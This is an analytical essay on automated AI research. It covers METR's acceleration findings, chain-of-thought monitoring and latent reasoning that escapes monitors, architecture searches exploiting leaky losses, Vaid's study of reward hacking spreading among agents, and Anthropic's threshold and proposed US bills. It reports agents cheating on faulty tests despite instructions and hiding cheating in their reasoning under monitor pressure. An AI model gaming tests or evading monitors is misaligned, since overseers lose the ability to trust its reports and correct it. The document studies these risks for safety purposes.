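METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding is hard to evaluate because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public report. The finding also doesn't settle whether a shortage of compute would halt a software-only explosion. That question is about what happens when the supply of chips stops growing, and Anthropic's supply was still growing during the period METR observed.

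METR's other main measure is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's original plot, as Newsroom America describes it, showed the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the late summer of 2027. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But the gains are clearest on tasks with checkable answers. An agent could complete a month's programming by itself and still be poor at deciding which architecture to work on.

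METR's report led many people to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz puts the current pace several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Because the extrapolation uses Anthropic's own data, it isn't an independent check on METR's findings.

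Cotra's extrapolation gives an even shorter timeline, with superintelligence within a year if each gain in capability keeps speeding up the next. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It holds only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and one year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to tell whether that will happen.

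## Would people still understand and be able to check the designs?

People could still test the designs that an automated search produces, but they would probably understand fewer of them. Some current safety methods rely on features of the transformer, and a search for a lower loss won't preserve those features unless someone makes them a requirement. A search can also lower the loss by exploiting a fault in the test. Both problems would exist even if research went no faster than it does now.

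### Tools made for transformers

Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. Researchers have developed much of it on transformers, and some of its tools depend on how a transformer is built. For example, the last step of a model like GPT-2 small scores the possible next tokens by comparing a token's final vector with the vocabulary's vectors. A tool called the logit lens makes the same comparison after an earlier layer, such as layer 6, to show which token scores highest at that point. This works because every layer adds to the same 768 numbers, called the residual stream, so an intermediate vector has roughly the same form as the final one. DeepSeek-V4 has several parallel residual streams, so researchers would first have to work out how to combine them.

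Attention scores give a rough idea of which earlier words the model used when processing a token. Most of Kimi K3's layers keep a running memory and don't produce these scores.

Probes carry over more easily. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to detect some property of its behaviour. Training one requires only these vectors and some labelled examples, so probes can work on almost any architecture, though researchers have to train a new one for each model.

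### Reasoning in writing

A change of architecture could do the most damage to a simpler method of checking a model, which is to read what it writes while it works on a problem. This text is called its chain of thought, and a second program can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a transformer has to write down some of its reasoning. Inside GPT-2 small, information moves up from layer 1 to layer 12 and across to later tokens, but it can't move from layer 12 back to layer 1. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in at layer 1.

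Models usually write in ordinary language because they learned to write from human text. For example, some have written "Let's hack" when planning to cheat. But a model only needs to write down the steps it can't do internally. A harmful act that takes little planning might leave no trace in the text, and the written steps of even a long plan could look innocent.

Some newer designs let a model reason without writing text. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In a network the size of GPT-2 small, a token is one of 50,257 options and carries less than 16 bits of information, while a vector of 768 16-bit numbers has room for 12,288 bits. Each step can therefore pass on far more detail, but it leaves no text for a monitor to read.

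Kimi K3's running memory doesn't have this effect, because it passes from token to token within a layer. A late layer's result still has to become a token before an early layer can use it. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suggest that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and that they document the decision if they release the model.

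### Monitoring without the text

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much monitoring suffers when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. It compared versions of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, a version that answered directly got 25.5% right, two that reasoned in vectors (latent reasoning) got about 56%, and one that wrote out its working got 61.9%. The latent reasoning therefore improved accuracy.

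The team then added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and trained the models to follow it. A monitor had to detect when the hint had changed a model's answer, which the researchers could check by asking the same question without the hint. They found that the kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

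A probe on the vectors behind the answer was the most consistent monitor. Reading the model's written reasoning could work as well in mathematics, where the reasoning often didn't lead to the answer the model gave, but it was less useful for common-sense questions. On those questions, the model that answered directly was more accurate than the one that wrote out its reasoning (68.3% against 62.9%), so the written reasoning can't have been necessary for the calculation.

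These results are encouraging, but the models were tiny and the probe learned from examples in which the researchers already knew the truth. Labelled examples of a model secretly planning sabotage are much harder to get.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can read latent reasoning directly. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that the vectors encode meaningful steps in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and that steering the vectors in certain directions improves the models' reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns earlier papers interpreted as reasoning also appear in untrained models. Untrained models have random weights and don't reason, so such a pattern is poor evidence of reasoning by itself. This objection applies less to the steering results, because they come from changing the vectors and measuring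 the effect. But an engineer may be able to steer a model's answer without knowing how the model reached it.

Monitoring models' written reasoning could become less useful even if architectures stay the same. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without writing any reasoning, which already casts doubt on the method's future.

### Could a search look for designs that are easier to inspect?

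Automated design could also help with this problem, because a search optimises whatever score people give it. ASI-Arch's judge, for example, could also have rated designs on how easy they are to inspect. So far, the evidence that this might work comes from training methods and designs made by people rather than from automated searches.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training objective that makes a model's written reasoning more useful to a monitor. The objective worked both on models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor and on models without that problem. Nobody knows whether the gains would last if the model were trained further or tried to evade the monitor.

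One of the latent designs that Ferreira and colleagues tested includes a decoder, a second network trained to turn each vector back into a written step. In mathematics, monitors that read the decoded text did about as well as the probe, but on common-sense questions they did not. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers who want to base a safety case on monitoring will need either a translator of this kind or AI systems that keep reasoning in readable text. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

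The layers that doubleAI's agent wrote as code are another partial example. An engineer can read a 20-line program, unlike a matrix of a million weights, but the program's inputs are still learned vectors.

Readability is easy to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. But if a search optimised those ratings, it might favour designs that reach the answer some other way and then write a clear account of their reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a similar problem in training. When Baker and colleagues made a monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it. A laboratory would need a second measure of readability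 that the search never optimises, just as it needs validation text that the model never trains on.

### How a design can see the answer

The loss is open to the same kind of exploitation. Suppose a text has three tokens, represented by the numbers 2, 5 and 8. At the second token, the model has to predict the third. An agent writes a layer that averages each token with its neighbours on both sides, so the value at the second position is:

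(2 + 5 + 8) / 3 = 5

The network already has the 2 and the 5, so it can recover the token it is supposed to predict:

3 × 5 − 2 − 5 = 8

Gradient descent will tend to exploit this, because copying the answer lowers the loss so much. Validation loss doesn't expose the problem, because the program also measures it with the whole passage loaded at once. The design fails when it has to write something new, because the next token doesn't exist yet.

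An engineer can catch the leak by changing only the last token. If the 8 becomes an 11, the average at the second position rises from 5 to 6, even though the tokens up to that position are the same. A layer that averages only the current token and the one before it gives 3.5 in both cases, so it passes. ASI-Arch ran a test of this kind on its larger models. The engineer has to try many passages and positions, because a gate might let later tokens affect the output only for certain inputs, and ignore tiny rounding differences.

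A suspiciously low loss is a less reliable warning. Suppose a design has a loss of 3.28 without a leak, and a leak then reveals one token in twenty. If those tokens are otherwise typical and the model now predicts them perfectly, the loss falls by 5%, to about 3.12. ASI-Arch's loss filter rejected small models only when they beat DeltaNet by more than 10%. A leaky design that would otherwise have matched DeltaNet would pass that filter and rank among the best designs in the search, unless the system's code check caught it.

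A search that keeps the highest-scoring designs will also keep a design whose high score comes from an accidental leak. Language-model agents can also exploit a test knowingly, even after reading instructions that forbid it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid tested whether agents learn it from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could always report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, and 4% among those who saw only honest work.

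Marking a cheat as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Even without a teammate's example, one sentence in the instructions could make agents cheat more often. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An automated search follows much the same rule, since it keeps any change that improves the score.

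With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but the number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. Starting again with a fresh agent also stopped most of the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

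The rates can't be applied directly to architecture search, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. But ASI-Arch and Genesys both give agents earlier designs to build on, so many later designs would be based on a leaky one near the top of the ranking, even if the agents had no tendency to cheat.

Vaid's results suggest that an operator should delete a rejected cheat from the shared record rather than just label it. But agents also learn from failures, and Genesys improved much less without the results of earlier training runs. An operator might therefore delete only the code and keep a warning about the fault.

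### Designs that nobody can explain

In the agent searches, people set the goal, the budget and the tests a design had to pass, and mostly left the details of the structure to the agents. Writing such tests takes a different skill from designing a layer, which requires an idea of why the layer should work. The test writer has to imagine how a layer could pass the test without working.

An explanation is useful when something breaks. Moonshot's engineers could fix the runaway attention scores in Kimi K2 because they knew which weights produced them. If a component that nobody understands fails two months into a large training run, engineers can only try changes and see what happens. Engineers can also use an explanation to predict a failure before any test. For example, an engineer who knows that DeltaNet's memory has a fixed size can expect it to lose details in a long text.

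Human designs often lack good explanations too, and engineers already depend more on tests than on theory. Vaswani and colleagues offered only a suspicion about why dividing attention scores by √d helped. In 2020, Shazeer combined Swish with a gate in a design that is now standard, but he gave no explanation for its success and credited "divine benevolence". Zhao and colleagues had to test 19 human-designed changes in training to find out which helped, and one of the two most reliable then collapsed at a larger size.

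Automation would produce more designs and leave less time to study each one. Researchers have studied the transformer since 2017. If a person spent half a working day on each of ASI-Arch's 1,773 small designs, the review would take about three and a half years. But only five of those designs reached the final test, and a small team could study five in depth. ASI-Arch also wrote an explanation of each idea. A language model can write a convincing explanation that is wrong, so an engineer would have to test it, for instance by removing the component that is supposed to help and training the model again, which takes a few GPU-hours at small scale.

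The problem gets harder if AI systems also write the tests and read the results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, to the point where people might struggle to understand and control those processes.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Zinner describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and the pace seems likely to accelerate further.

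On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

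Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more thoroughly. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's older policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The current policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

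In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model crossed a laboratory's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the policy. Three months later the company declared in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, but Zinner found no announcement elsewhere.

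Outsiders can't check the declaration, because it rests on forecasts and Anthropic had METR leave forecasts for future models out of its public assessment. Outside review has still been useful. When METR examined Anthropic's February report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most of what the public knows about AI risks comes from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up.

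At Google DeepMind, people still guide or contribute to most code changes, but only because the agents need the help. That need could shrink quickly, and keeping people in charge would then require a deliberate rule. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, co-wrote the 2025 paper that urged developers to consider monitoring when they choose an architecture, but the paper presents personal views, not company policy.

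### What would a ban prohibit?

Some members of the US Congress want the law to set the limits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

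After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement and thought it might attract Republican support. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that a separate bill from Representative Ro Khanna, the Human Control Over AI Act, would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has put safeguards in place.

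Supporters argue that the possible harm is too large to wait for proof. Khanna speaks of a "civilizational extinction risk" (Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, 2026), and Casar wants people to have better control before the process goes further. The companies' own statements give this argument some weight. Anthropic writes that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems, and admits in its prospectus that it has recognised past accelerations only afterwards.

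Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do, even if they have done no harm, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. Instead, it bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' press release states that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use.

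Lorica also asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Each obvious definition has a problem.

| What the law might ban | What it would cover | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps to improve AI | Claude writing training code, AlphaEvolve speeding up Gemini's training, even DARTS | It includes ordinary programming tools and searches from 2018 |
| AI that designs and builds its successor entirely alone | Probably nothing that exists today | A company could avoid it by having one person approve each step |
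| AI that doubles the pace of progress | Possibly Anthropic's newest models | Nobody can observe the pace without AI, and METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AI able to automate AI research | Today's leading models, by the sponsors' account | Ability depends on the time, tools and chips the model gets |

In the speedrun, for example, Claude Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in one day and 82% in nearly nine days. A regulator that tested the model for a day would have judged it much less able to automate research than a regulator that tested it for longer.

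Supporters could reply that many laws use terms such as "reckless" and leave regulators and courts to work out the details, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create an agency that could do this. That answer is reasonable for licences and inspections but weaker for prison sentences, because people need to know in advance what is illegal. Congress could instead require human approval for every full-size training run. Such runs are few and use enormous numbers of chips, so inspectors could find them. But the rule would miss agents that improve a finished model or do most of their research in small runs.
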